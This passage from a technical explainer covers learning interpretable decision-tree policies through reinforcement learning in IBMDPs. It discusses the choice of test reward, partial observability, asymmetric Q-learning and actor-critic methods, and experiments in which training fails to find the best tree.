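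On the grid, this changes which tree is best. At ζ = 0, the one-test tree has a return of 48.76, slightly less than the 49.75 from always moving down, although its return in the base MDP is twice as high.

The table compares five policies, with the discount factor for base actions at 0.99 throughout.

| Policy | Nodes | Tests discounted, ζ = 0.5 | Tests discounted, ζ = −0.01 | Tests undiscounted, ζ = −0.01 |
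|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always down | 1 | 49.75 | 49.75 | 49.75 |
| One test of x | 3 | 73.89 | 48.26 | 98.00 |
| One test of x, then y on the left only | 5 | 73.71 | 47.90 | 98.00 |
| Tests of x and y everywhere | 7 | 65.53 | 31.36 | 97.00 |
| Endless testing | none | 50.00 | −1.00 | falls without limit |

The five-node tree moves down from the upper-left cell, which is also optimal. In the last column, its return is 0.007 lower than the three-node tree's. The 2026 paper gives formulas for the same five policies, but two contain algebraic errors. Its final formula for the seven-node tree omits one of the four starting cells, and its formula for the five-node tree has a wrong term in ζ. The table uses the corrected formulas.

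When tests are discounted and ζ = −0.01, the agent does best by always moving down, regardless of its position. The same penalty works well under the 2021 scheme. This difference explains why the later papers use positive values. Discounting limits the value of endless testing to ζ/(1 − γ), so ζ can be positive, and on the grid it has to be positive to make up for the delay. At ζ = 0.5, the one-test tree beats both trivial policies by about 24.

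Kohler and colleagues plot the returns of these five policies against ζ, along with a randomised policy that is not a tree but outscores them over most of the range. Among deterministic policies, they mark the single leaf, which always takes the same action, as best for ζ below 0, the one-test tree as best between 0 and 1, and endless testing as best above 1. These boundaries are approximate, since the one-test tree overtakes the single leaf at ζ ≈ 0.02 and endless testing overtakes the one-test tree at ζ ≈ 0.98.

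The plot leaves out policies that test forever in only some of the cells. With these included, the one-test tree stops being the best deterministic policy even earlier, at ζ ≈ 0.96. From the upper-left cell, the agent needs two unrewarded moves to reach the goal. When a test gives almost as much reward as the goal, the agent loses more reward by making those moves than it can recover later. The best policy then acts normally in three cells and tests forever in the upper-left one, so extraction would never finish on it. At ζ = 0.97, this policy's return is 97.62, against 97.51 for the one-test tree.

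As ζ rises further, testing forever becomes better than acting in more of the cells, and at ζ = 1 it is at least as good in all of them. In 2023, Kohler and colleagues required ζ to be smaller than the largest base reward, since otherwise never acting would always be optimal. They add that learning algorithms can still end up with a policy that never acts despite this restriction, and in some cells of the grid such a policy can even be optimal. The 2026 experiments sampled ζ between 0 and 1, and the one-test tree remains the right target for about 94% of that range.

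When rewards are negative, discounting favors more tests instead of fewer, because each test delays a penalty. In the PrereqWorld version with seven items, the best possible return is −4 without discounting. With ζ = −0.01 and both discount factors at 0.99, endless testing has a return of −1, so an agent with no cap on tests does best by never making anything. Topin and colleagues report that their PPO agent trained faster on this task with both discount factors at 1 than at 0.99. They give no reason, but the higher return from endless testing may be part of it.

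### Choosing a value

Kohler and colleagues leave open how to choose ζ for a desired balance between readability and performance, and nobody has yet published a rule for it. To find a good value for the grid, they worked out the return of each candidate tree as a function of ζ. Their 2023 paper did the same for small classification tasks and settled on ζ = 0.5 because this value made the intended tree optimal by the largest margin. This works for a test problem with a known answer, but someone who wants a tree for a new problem does not have the candidates to compare.

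The practical alternative is to train with many values of ζ and look at the resulting trees, which multiplies the computation needed for training. The tree's size also does not change smoothly with ζ. In 2023, Kohler and colleagues tried eleven values from −1 to 1 on two small classification data sets, iris and wine, and obtained only three different trees on each.

These jumps are inherent to the method because, for a fixed discounting scheme, each tree's return is a straight line in ζ whose slope is the discounted number of tests. The best tree at a given ζ is the one whose line is highest there. Raising ζ can only move the optimum towards trees that make more tests along the visited paths, and the optimum jumps where two lines cross. Some trees never have the highest line, so no value of ζ makes them the unique optimum. The seven-node tree on the grid is an example, though losing it doesn't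 matter there. On a larger problem, the missing tree could be a medium-sized one that a user would prefer to both its smaller and its larger neighbour.

The ζ that makes a tree optimal may also not be the one that makes it easiest to learn. In PotholeWorld, Topin and colleagues found that PPO reached the optimal policy less often with ζ = −0.01 than with ζ = 0. When Kohler and colleagues reran CartPole, the best settings of both their algorithms combined a depth limit with ζ = +0.01, which rewards testing. If a user needs a tree of a certain depth, a depth limit is more dependable than ζ because it sets the maximum directly. ζ then only has to discourage unnecessary tests within that limit.

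## Why the agent's limited view makes the problem hard

A well-chosen ζ makes the intended tree the best policy, but the agent has to find that tree while seeing only the feature bounds. Results from the 1990s on learning with a restricted view explain much of the difficulty.

### The IBMDP as a partially observable problem

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. At each step the agent instead receives an observation, which depends on the hidden state and may be noisy. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that steers by camera and cannot tell from a single image how fast it is moving.

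Kohler and colleagues apply this idea to the IBMDP in their 2026 paper. Their partially observable IBMDP, or POIBMDP, has the same states, actions, rewards and transitions as the IBMDP, plus an observation function that hides the base state and shows only the feature bounds. They write that earlier work on IBMDPs had not made the connection with POMDPs, but their 2023 paper had already described tree learning as the search for a memoryless policy in a POMDP.

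The 2026 paper also places the POIBMDP in two narrower classes. In a mixed-observability MDP, the agent sees only some components of the state. In a hidden-mode MDP, the environment follows one of several sets of transition rules, called modes, and the agent does not know which one applies. Each base state of a POIBMDP acts as a mode because it determines the result of every test. The mode can change only when the agent takes a base action.

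### Why the usual remedies are not available

The standard way to handle a hidden state is for the agent to remember all its observations and actions. From these it can work out a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes how this turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP with infinitely many states, each of them a belief. A version that needs less computation treats the last few observations as the state. Song and colleagues credit it with notable successes on Atari games.

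On the grid, an agent with memory can reach the goal from any starting cell without any tests, by moving right once and then down. This plan has a return of 98.76, close to the optimum of 99.0. But the agent takes different actions at the same root bounds, which a tree cannot do. Policies based on beliefs or on recent observations have the same problem.

Another common remedy is to train an expert that sees the hidden state, then train a policy without that access to imitate it. Song and colleagues note that this fails when the agent must act purely to gather information. An expert that sees the full IBMDP state makes no tests when ζ is negative, so the policy has none to imitate. VIPER avoids this because CART chooses the tests instead of the expert.

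### What an observation is worth

In an MDP, the value of a state depends only on what happens after it. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, define the value of an observation o under a policy π as an average over the states that could lie behind it:

V(o) = Σₛ P(s | o) V(s)

Here P(s | o) is the occupancy distribution, the long-run probability that the hidden state is s when the agent observes o. It depends on π, because the policy determines which states the agent visits.

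Singh and colleagues assume that every policy keeps returning to every state. The grid breaks this assumption because an agent that reaches the goal never leaves it, so in the long run it is always there. Weighting each visit by the discount factor avoids this problem. With all steps discounted at 0.99, as in the 2026 paper, the goal accounts for 98% of the weighted visits to the root observation if the agent follows the one-test tree. If the agent always moves down, the goal and the lower-left cell, where it can get stuck, each account for 49.75%.

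A change of policy therefore affects an observation's value by changing both what happens afterwards and the mixture of states behind the observation. For example, if the one-test tree's left-hand leaf switches from "right" to "down", the agent gets stuck in the lower-left cell, so the average immediate reward for moving down at the root, without testing, falls from about 0.98 to about 0.5. Kohler and colleagues give this as a reason why Q-learning struggles on POIBMDPs, since updating one observation can shift the values of all the others.

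The agent's limited view also removes a guarantee that ordinary reinforcement learning relies on. In an MDP, switching to an action with a higher Q-value never lowers the return. On the grid with ζ = 0.5, the best tree makes one test. Averaged over the states in which the agent sees the root observation, moving down at once has a Q-value about 0.25 higher than testing, because the agent is nearly always in the goal already and a test only delays the next reward. But if the agent makes this switch, it always moves down and its return drops from 73.89 to 49.75, so the usual rule for improving a policy leads away from the best tree.

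### What a one-step update can distinguish

Q-learning can run on observations as if they were states. Singh and colleagues proved that, with a fixed exploring policy, it then converges to values that satisfy

Q(o, a) = average immediate reward + γ × average of maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′)

where o′ is the next observation and both averages run over the states behind o. These values depend on the exploring policy, which is not the case in an MDP. They can also be wrong, because the update looks only one step ahead and treats everything with the same next observation alike.

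This is especially damaging in an IBMDP because every base action leads back to the same observation, the root, so two base actions taken at the same leaf can differ only in their immediate reward. In the left-hand column of the grid, all four moves earn 0 and lead to (0, 2, 0, 2), so they converge to the same value and the agent has no reason to prefer going right. The moves in the right-hand column also tie, because any action in the goal earns 1. CartPole has much the same problem, since every push earns the same reward until the pole falls.

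Topin and colleagues' algorithms avoid this problem through asymmetric learning, in which a function that takes the full state as input provides the target. But the occupancy distribution still depends on the policy.

### Randomised policies can beat every tree

Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. Singh and colleagues show with a two-state example that in a POMDP, a random memoryless policy can beat every deterministic one. Both states give the same observation. Action A earns R in one state and −R in the other, and action B does the reverse. The agent changes state when it earns R and otherwise stays put. A deterministic memoryless policy always repeats the same action, so at best it earns R once and −R at every later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, its return is at most −98. Choosing between A and B by coin toss has an expected return of 0, and alternating between them, which needs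 memory, returns at least 98.

On the grid, the corresponding policy never tests, and instead moves right or down with equal probability. From the lower-left and upper-right cells, one move reaches the goal and the other wastes a step by hitting the wall, so the return is 98.02. From the upper-left cell, both moves bring the agent closer to the goal, and the return is 97.04. Starting at the goal gives 100, so the average over the four cells is 98.27. The formula in the appendix of the 2026 paper gives about 98.5 because it lets the agent reach the goal from the upper-left cell in a single move.

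When tests are discounted, the coin toss beats every deterministic memoryless policy until ζ reaches about 0.98. When tests are undiscounted and ζ = −0.01, the setting Topin and colleagues mostly used, the coin toss still narrowly beats the one-test tree, which has a return of 98.00.

This makes trouble for methods that learn action probabilities. Suppose the agent follows the one-test tree but, each time it is at the root, skips the test with some probability and moves down instead. With ζ = 0.5 and tests discounted, the returns are:

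| Probability of skipping the test | Return |
|---|---|
| 0 (the one-test tree) | 73.89 |
| 0.5 | 81.92 |
| 0.9 | 90.59 |
| 1 (always down) | 49.75 |

If a policy-gradient method started from the best tree, the return would rise as the agent skipped more tests. An occasional test is enough to free an agent stuck in the lower-left cell, and the rest of the time the agent collects its reward without delay. But extraction keeps only the most probable action at each observation, which is "down" when its probability is 0.9. The extracted tree is a single leaf with a return of 49.75, worse than the starting tree. Because the best memoryless policy can be stochastic, Kohler and colleagues advise against policy-gradient methods in principle.

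It is less clear how often randomness helps outside constructed examples. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments from 2023 that cast doubt on whether stochastic memoryless policies are generally better. Choosing at random works unusually well in the grid because a wrong move wastes only one step, whereas a few wrong pushes in CartPole can end the episode.

### No policy is best everywhere

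An MDP has a policy that is optimal from every state at once, so an algorithm can improve a policy state by state. In a POMDP, a memoryless policy may have to trade off the value of one observation against that of another. Singh and colleagues construct a problem in which two observations lead to different hidden states that look the same to the agent. Action A earns a reward in one hidden state and a penalty in the other, and the reverse is true for action B. Making A more probable raises the value of one of the earlier observations and lowers that of the other, so no memoryless policy maximises both.

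Kohler and colleagues find a similar conflict among the hidden states of the grid. If the agent is in the upper-right cell and hasn't tested anything, always moving down returns 99, because the goal is directly below. With ζ = 0.5, the one-test tree returns 73.88 from there. From the lower-left cell, the tree also returns 73.88, but always moving down returns 0. The agent has the same root observation in both cells, so it cannot choose a different policy for each.

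Defining "optimal" therefore requires a rule for weighing the states against one another. Singh and colleagues recommend the average reward per step, which gives each policy a single score. The IBMDP papers instead average the discounted return over the starting distribution. This also gives each policy a single score, so the best tree is well defined, but an algorithm can't find it by maximizing each observation's value separately.

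### How large the search is

In 1994, Michael Littman proved that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy for a POMDP is NP-hard, even when all the transitions and rewards are known. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding the best randomised memoryless policy is also NP-hard. Kaelbling (1996) adds that even the best mapping from observations to actions can perform very poorly.

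The obvious approach is to try every policy. With |A| actions and |O| observations there are |A|^|O| deterministic memoryless policies. Consider a small IBMDP with two features, one midpoint threshold (p = 1), two base actions and a cap of two tests per decision. The agent can encounter 17 observations:

- one before any test;
- four after one test, since either feature can fall in its upper or lower half;
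- twelve after two tests, of which eight come from testing the same feature twice and four from testing each feature once.

At each of the first five observations, the agent can choose any of two tests and two base actions. At the other twelve, it must choose one of the two base actions. This gives 4⁵ × 2¹² = 4,194,304 policies. With four base actions, as on the grid, there are about 130 billion.

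Kohler and colleagues gave a bound of (2pn)^M in 2023, with n features and at most M tests. Here it comes to 16, one fewer than the true number of observations. The bound counts only sequences of exactly M tests, so it leaves out the root and the observations after one test, although it also counts some observations twice. Summing (2pn)^k for k from 0 to M gives 21, which is a valid bound.

The problem is easier than the number of policies suggests, because most policies differ only at observations the agent never reaches. The 4.2 million policies produce only 202 different trees. For CartPole with p = 3, there are 30,002 trees with at most two tests on any path, and a fast simulator could score them all. But the number of trees roughly squares with each additional level. CartPole has about 10.8 billion trees with at most three tests on any path, so exhaustive search is realistic only for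 very shallow trees.

### What the hardness result leaves open

Littman's theorem concerns POMDPs in general. Kohler and colleagues cite it but do not prove that POIBMDPs are equally hard, and POIBMDPs have structure that general POMDPs lack. Their observations contain no noise, and the hidden base state does not change while the agent examines it. In the special case of classification, the agent's base actions do not affect the next state, and the partial observability disappears. Song and colleagues note that planning in POMDPs is intractable in the worst case, but that problems met in practice often have properties that make them easier.

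In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh (1998) tested how much the worst case matters by running Sarsa(λ) on four POMDPs from the literature, treating observations as states. Sarsa(λ) is a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent observations and actions, so each new reward updates the estimates for many earlier steps.

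| Problem | Memoryless policies | Result of Sarsa(λ) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 6 grid with obstacles | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 416 steps in total from 46 starting cells | 416 for the best memoryless policy, 404 with full sight |
| Office with 89 states | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | Goal reached in 77% of trials | 44.6% and 58.6% for two earlier methods |
| 4 × 3 maze | 4,096 | Reward of 0.024 per step | Best memoryless policy; about 0.11 to 0.12 with memory |
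| Shuttle between two docks | 243 | Reward of 1.02 per step | Best memoryless policy; about 1.8 with memory |

In three of the four problems, Loch and Singh could confirm that Sarsa(λ) had found the best memoryless policy, by checking every policy or by comparing it with the result of an exhaustive method. Nobody knows the best memoryless policy for the fourth problem, the office. The size of the search space mattered little, since the problem with the largest one was among those solved exactly. In the maze and the shuttle problem, though, even the best memoryless policy was poor.

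That weakness should matter less in an IBMDP, because the agent can obtain missing information by testing. It is unclear whether an algorithm can find the good policy. The four problems are encouraging on this point, but they don't closely resemble an IBMDP. Loch and Singh attribute the benefit of traces to looking several steps ahead, which can resolve the conflicting evidence that different hidden states give about the same action. An IBMDP requires looking ahead more than most problems do, since every base action returns the agent to the same observation and its consequences appear only after further tests. Kohler and colleagues included eligibility traces among the settings they tried on the two-by-two grid, and Q-learning still found the best tree only 3% of the time.

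## The changes made to standard learning algorithms

The ordinary Q-learning target cannot distinguish between base actions taken at the same leaf, because they all lead back to the root observation. On the grid, this leaves the four moves in the left-hand column tied. Topin and colleagues derived a better target in several steps.

### A tree agent and a leaf agent

The changes start from dividing the learner into a tree agent, which makes the tests, and a leaf agent, which picks the base action. The leaf agent does the same job as the agent in UTree, a method from the 1990s that grows a decision tree during reinforcement learning. UTree stores the agent's transitions in the leaves and splits a leaf when the data suggest that two leaves would represent the Q-function better. In an IBMDP, the tree agent does the splitting instead.

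The leaf agent never observes the root. It acts at a leaf l, receives a reward r from the base MDP, and next observes l′, the leaf where the following traversal ends. Its target is

r + γ_b maxₐ′ Q_leaf(l′, a′)

where a′ ranges over the base actions. Besides the tests, the tree agent has an extra action, "stop", which ends its traversal of the tree. It has two targets:

- ζ + γ_w maxₐ′ Q_tree(o′, a′) for a test that leads to the bounds o′;
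- maxₐ Q_leaf(o, a) for stopping at the bounds o.

The tree agent gets no reward from the base MDP. It learns whether a test was worthwhile from the leaf agent's estimate of the value of the resulting bounds.

This breaks the tie in the lower-left cell. With the one-test tree, moving right takes the agent to the right-hand leaf, where it collects all its reward, while hitting the wall takes it back to the left-hand leaf.

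### One Q-function instead of two

The tree agent's value for stopping only copies a number that the leaf agent already has, so the tree agent can look it up instead of learning it. The two Q-functions then cover separate sets of actions, and Topin and colleagues merge them into a single function Q(o, a) with two targets:

- r + γ_b maxₐ′ Q(l′, a′) after a base action, with a′ limited to base actions;
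- ζ + γ_w maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′) after a test, with a′ ranging over all actions.

Tests keep the ordinary target. The only change is to the target for a base action, which is based on the next leaf instead of the root. Topin and colleagues write that this change is sufficient to learn decision trees.

On the grid it falls short because the upper-right cell and the goal share the right-hand leaf of the one-test tree. From the upper-right cell, moving down reaches the goal and moving up hits the wall, but both moves earn 0 and lead to the right-hand leaf. In the goal, both moves earn 1 and lead to the same leaf. The targets for "up" and "down" are therefore equal on average, and an agent that chooses "up" never leaves the upper-right cell. Testing y as well would separate the two cells and make the targets differ, but the agent would then need a larger tree to learn the right moves than to represent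 them.

The merged target jumps from leaf to leaf and also leaves out the penalties for the tests in between, so ζ penalizes only the tests of the current decision. With ζ = −0.01 and undiscounted tests, the one-test tree starting from the upper-right cell has a total penalty of 1 in the IBMDP, but it would have a penalty of 0.01 under the merged target.

DQN learns from stored transitions that an exploring agent generated, and these may not pass through the leaf that the current policy would reach. To find that leaf, l′, the algorithm has to run the current policy from the new base state, one test at a time, until it picks a base action. Topin and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubles the computing time.

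### The omniscient Q-function

The next leaf depends only on the new base state and the current policy, so a function that receives the base state can learn to predict the leaf's value without a simulated traversal. Topin and colleagues add such a function and call it the omniscient Q-function, written U below. Its input is the full IBMDP state, and it supplies the value in every target, after tests as well as after base actions:

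y = r + γ U(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(o′, a′))

Here s′ is the next full state, o′ is the set of bounds it contains, and r is ζ after a test. The discount γ is γ_w after a test and γ_b after a base action. Training moves both Q and U towards y. The agent and the extraction procedure use only Q, so U can use the base state and the policy can still be extracted as a decision tree.

This formula uses Q to choose the next action and U only to evaluate it. If it used U for both, the target would describe an agent that knows its position and doesn't need tests.

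The full-state target fixes both faults of the merged target. U can assign different values to the goal and the upper-right cell, although they share a leaf. The target also returns to the root and counts every test on the way down, so ζ has its full weight again. Topin and colleagues also cite speed as an advantage. With Q alone, a reward earned at a leaf reaches the root one level of the tree at a time, whereas U can pass it to the earlier levels directly.

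### One update on the grid

Suppose that ζ = −0.01, γ_b = 0.99, tests are undiscounted, and U already holds the correct values for the one-test tree. Making the test at the root is then worth 99.00 in the goal, 98.00 in the two cells next to it, and 97.01 in the upper-left cell. The agent is in the lower-left cell and has just tested x ≤ 1, so it observes (0, 1, 0, 2). For the ordinary target, suppose that the masked Q-function, which sees only the bounds, gives a value of 98.00 for testing at the root.

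| Move | New cell | Ordinary target | Target from U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | goal | 0.99 × 98.00 = 97.02 | 0.99 × 99.00 = 98.01 |
| Down or left | lower-left (wall) | 97.02 | 0.99 × 98.00 = 97.02 |
| Up | upper-left | 97.02 | 0.99 × 97.01 = 96.04 |

Suppose the agent moves right, both functions hold 90 for that action, and the update target is 98.01. One of the algorithms that Topin and colleagues ran on CartPole used a learning rate of 0.3 for the omniscient function, U, and 0.01 for the masked function, Q. U's entry then rises to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 98.01 = 92.40, and Q's entry rises to 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 98.01 = 90.08. U gets the higher rate because Q learns from U's values.

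U's entry applies only to the lower-left cell, but Q's entry covers the whole left-hand leaf, so updates from the upper-left cell also change Q's entry. From the upper-left cell, moving right and moving down both have a target of 97.02. Averaged over the two cells, moving right has the higher target as long as the agent sometimes visits the lower cell.

The margin is smaller at the right-hand leaf. "Down" is better than "up" by 0.99 in the upper-right cell, and the two are equal in the goal. If one visit in 50 comes from the upper-right cell, their averages differ by only 0.02 on values of about 99, so a small error in U could reverse their ranking.

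### What correct targets leave unsolved

The root is harder still. As with ζ = 0.5, moving down without a test can look better than testing, even though the best tree makes the test. Here, moving down gains 0.01 in three of the four cells and loses 0.98 in the lower-left one, so testing looks better only if the lower-left cell accounts for more than about 1% of the agent's visits to the root.

That share is 0.25% under the one-test tree when later visits are discounted, so Q-learning may not keep the best tree after finding it, even if the values in U are perfect.

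Exploration and episode length change these shares. If every episode ended after ten moves, the lower-left cell would account for 2.5% of the visits and the algorithm would choose testing. Training settings unrelated to the tree's quality can therefore affect whether the algorithm keeps the tree.

### CUSTARD with three algorithms

Topin and colleagues applied these changes to three existing algorithms, producing a version of CUSTARD from each. One of the algorithms is dueling DQN, whose neural network estimates the value of a state and the values of the actions separately, then combines them into a Q-function. The CUSTARD version has two Q-functions, both trained on the target y. On CartPole, the masked Q-function receives the eight bounds, and the omniscient one receives all twelve numbers of the IBMDP state.

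The 2026 paper by Kohler and colleagues gives pseudocode for this algorithm with two errors that would affect an implementation. It picks the next action from the current observation instead of the next observation. It also updates a stored copy of the masked network, but the target uses a copy of the full-state network, which would then never change. Their tabular version has the right formula.

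In PPO, the actor becomes the tree, so it receives only the bounds. The critic receives the full state and is used only to compute advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. The actor and critic are separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They cannot share layers, because a shared layer would pass the base state to the actor. Topin and colleagues train the critic on bootstrapped targets, whereas the pseudocode in the 2026 paper uses the discounted rewards collected from each step to the end of the episode.

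The remaining algorithm, model-free episodic control (MFEC), has no neural network. It stores past estimates in a table and estimates the value of a new situation from its nearest neighbours there. The original method updates an entry by keeping the larger of the old value and the new estimate. This suits deterministic problems, where the best result so far can always be repeated. In an IBMDP, different states can share the same bounds, so the best result may have come from a lucky state. On the grid, the entry for moving down at the root would keep the value earned in the goal cell, however often the same move failed in the lower-left cell.

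Topin and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum with an ordinary update that has a learning rate, following a later method called neural episodic control. They worked down a list of six rates, from 1 to 0.001, until training converged, always setting the omniscient function's rate two places above the masked function's. The omniscient and masked rates were 0.3 and 0.01 for both CartPole and PotholeWorld, and 0.7 and 0.1 for PrereqWorld.

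### Asymmetric learning

Robotics researchers had reached a similar design earlier. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues used an early form of asymmetric learning to train robots in simulation, giving the actor only camera images and the critic the simulator's true state. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so the critic can use information the robot will never have. According to *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021), each image in those experiments showed virtually the whole workspace, so the tasks were in effect fully observable. That made them a weak test of whether the method copes with missing information.

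Baisero and Amato also found a flaw in critics that receive only the environment's state. If the policy has a memory, the state alone does not determine what the agent will do next, and the value of a state is generally not well defined. If the policy is memoryless, the value exists under mild assumptions but is usually a biased estimate of the agent's expected return. The problem is worst in tasks that require gathering information, because the state doesn't record whether the agent has already gathered it.

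Suppose that the critic in an IBMDP received the base state without the bounds. A test leaves the base state unchanged, so with undiscounted tests the one-step estimate of its benefit would be ζ + V(s) − V(s) = ζ. The critic would therefore estimate a loss of 0.01 for every test, regardless of the information gained. The critic of Topin and colleagues avoids this bias because it receives the full IBMDP state, which includes the bounds. A memoryless policy acts only on the bounds, so the critic's input determines the agent's action probabilities and the value is well defined.

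Baisero, Brett Daley and Amato extended the asymmetric idea to DQN in 2022. The 2026 paper by Kohler and colleagues gives the tabular form, asymmetric Q-learning. With x for the hidden state, the agent takes an action, computes y as above, and updates both tables:

U(x, a) ← (1 − α_u) U(x, a) + α_u y

Q(o, a) ← (1 − α_q) Q(o, a) + α_q y

Kohler and colleagues describe this as the tabular version of the DQN that Topin and colleagues modified in 2021, before the method had a formal definition. The equivalence holds for the final form of the 2021 algorithm, in which every target comes from U. The merged form that skips from leaf to leaf is a different algorithm because it omits the later test costs.

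Kohler and colleagues also define an asymmetric version of Sarsa, whose values include the effect of exploration. Their "asymmetric policy gradient" is not actually asymmetric, because its pseudocode has no function of the full state. The algorithm averages the sampled returns for each observation and action and shifts the policy towards the action with the best average.

### The gradient for a masked actor

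For actor-critic methods, the 2023 paper by Kohler and colleagues supplied a justification that the 2021 paper lacked. If a policy π with parameters θ depends only on the bounds o, the gradient of its return J is

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ ∇ log π(a | o) × Q(s, a) ]

E averages over the full states s that the policy visits, with later visits discounted, and over the actions it takes there. Q(s, a) is the policy's true Q-function on the full state. The formula is the standard policy gradient theorem. It applies because an IBMDP is an MDP and the theorem only requires the policy to be differentiable in θ, not to use the whole state.

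If the policy is a table with one adjustable number θ(o, a) for each observation and action, the formula becomes

∂J/∂θ(o, a) = Σₛ p(s)/(1 − γ) × π(a | o) × A(s, a)

For each full state s whose bounds are o, the critic computes the advantage of action a, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The actor, which does not see the full state, receives the sum of these advantages, each weighted by p(s), the discounted share of visits to s.

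Even a correct gradient leads away from the best tree on the grid, because skipping the test some of the time raises the return. With ζ = −0.01 and undiscounted tests, skipping the test 1% of the time raises the return by about 0.0075.

PPO does not follow this gradient even with a perfect critic. As Kohler and colleagues point out, ordinary PPO doesn't follow the policy gradient either. PPO makes several passes over each batch of data, and once an action's probability has moved beyond the clipping range, that sample stops contributing to the update. The remaining samples determine the update's direction, which may not be one that increases the return. Common implementations also omit the discounting in p(s) and weight all visited states equally.

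Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, follows the theory more closely. It rescales the gradient and limits the size of each step. Kohler and colleagues built an asymmetric version whose update direction is guaranteed to increase the return if the gradient is accurate, but with a learned critic the gradient is only approximately accurate.

### When a full-state critic helps

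The policy gradient formula shows that a full-state critic is valid, but not that it works better than a critic limited to observations. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) addresses that question for policies that act on an "agent state" z, which is any summary of past observations that the agent updates as it goes. In the simplest case, a memoryless policy, z is just the latest observation.

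A critic usually learns by bootstrapping, so its estimates settle where they match their own targets. Lambrechts and colleagues note that if the critic receives both the hidden state and z, this point is the policy's true Q-function, because the pair contains everything that determines what happens next. A critic that receives only z also has such a point, but it generally differs from the true Q-function. On the grid, this critic gives all the moves in the left-hand column the same wrong value.

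They then compare upper bounds on the error of two versions of an actor-critic algorithm after a finite amount of training. The bound for the observation-only critic has extra terms caused by aliasing, which occurs when z loses some of the information in the agent's history about the hidden state. These terms measure the difference between the probabilities of the hidden states given the full history and given z alone. The bound for the full-state critic doesn't have these terms, so that critic's advantage should be largest where aliasing is severe.

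IBMDPs are a severe case, because every base action erases what the agent has learned about the state.

A smaller upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller. The analysis covers critics that are linear in fixed features, not neural networks, and policies that give every action a positive probability. Kohler and colleagues (2026) read the paper as proof that some asymmetric algorithms should in theory learn better memoryless policies, which they call "exactly what we wish for". But a better stochastic policy may give a worse tree once extraction keeps only the most probable actions, as happens on the grid.

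Kohler and colleagues left these algorithms to future work because they require estimates of the occupancy distribution for each candidate policy, which means running each new policy many times. Lambrechts and colleagues need only samples from the discounted distribution. In their method, the agent draws a stopping time from a geometric distribution with success rate 1 − γ, runs the policy until then, and uses the state it has reached. At γ = 0.99 this takes 99 steps on average before each critic update can start, whereas Q-learning can update after every step. The samples also go out of date when the policy changes. The method is feasible on a small grid but needs roughly a hundred times as much experience per update, and in an IBMDP part of that experience is tests.

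Song and colleagues note that even with access to the hidden state during training, learning a near-optimal policy for a POMDP is, in the worst case, as hard as computing one from a complete description of the problem. They are discussing policies with memory, but for memoryless policies, Littman proved that this computation is NP-hard. For tasks that require actions that only gather information, such as the tests in an IBMDP, Song and colleagues consider asymmetric actor-critic methods necessary, even though they are more demanding.

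## How training fails in experiments

Topin and colleagues reported good final results for CUSTARD on most of their tasks, but their appendix shows that this took a lot of tuning. Kohler and colleagues later ran the same kind of algorithm on problems small enough that they could work out the best tree in advance, and it often failed to find that tree.

### Signs of trouble in 2021

PotholeWorld, the three-lane road task, caused the most trouble. PPO did worse there with p = 10 and with a negative ζ, and Topin and colleagues also tried larger networks, another learning rate and another discount factor. As with the learning rates for MFEC, the published figures come from settings that worked, and the paper gives no failure rates for the rest. VIPER needed less tuning. Its settings followed the guidelines in the original VIPER paper, and higher values gave similar policies.

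The DQN version also used far more experience than VIPER's expert, if the appendix is correct. On PotholeWorld, the expert trained for one million steps, while the appendix lists one million episodes for CUSTARD. Each move covers at most one unit of the 50-unit road, so an episode takes at least 50 moves, and CUSTARD would have trained on at least 50 times as many steps. But "episodes" may be a mistake for "steps". Kohler and colleagues gave the algorithm one million steps when they reran the CartPole experiments with what they took to be the same budget.

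PPO's published result on PotholeWorld is close to a failure, because its trees earned hardly more than a single leaf would. Over 50 trials PPO averaged a reward of 45.39, with trees of average depth 1.04, and the best possible reward is 50. A single leaf that always stays in the first lane collects 90% of the distance travelled, which comes to between 45.0 and 45.4, depending on whether the last move counts in full when it passes the end of the road.

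### Seven tasks with sixteen points

In 2023, Kohler and colleagues tested asymmetric PPO and asymmetric TRPO on seven classification tasks. Each task has 16 points arranged in a four-by-four square, with two features and two classes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one, and then receives a new point at random. Each test halves the current interval of one feature (p = 1). A tree with two tests on every path labels all 16 points correctly. The query reward ζ is 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.99 for both tests and labels.

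Under the tasks' rules, the correct tree has a return of 66.5. A policy that tests forever has a return of 50, and so does the best one-test tree on the tasks where one test can label three quarters of the points correctly. A tree that always gives the same label has a return of 0, because each class has eight points. With a cap of two tests per decision, such a task has only the 17 observations and 202 distinct trees counted earlier, so a computer could score every tree almost instantly.

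Kohler and colleagues ran a standard implementation of both algorithms five times on every task, trying two learning rates and otherwise keeping the default settings. Neither algorithm consistently found the best tree. With so few learning rates and runs, this result alone does not rule out that other settings would work better. But the difficulties of partial observability do not arise in classification, so the failures there must have another cause.

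To find out why training fails, researchers built an exact version of the algorithm. An IBMDP with a depth cap has finitely many observations, and they knew its transition rules, so they could calculate the Q-function and the policy gradient without sampling. They stored the policy in a table. They then replaced parts of this version with neural networks like those in asymmetric PPO and TRPO.

| Policy | Q-function | Result |
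|---|---|---|
| Table | Exact | Consistently found the best policy |
| Table | Neural network | Some runs found it, many did not |
| Neural network | Exact | Settled on a worse policy after a few iterations |

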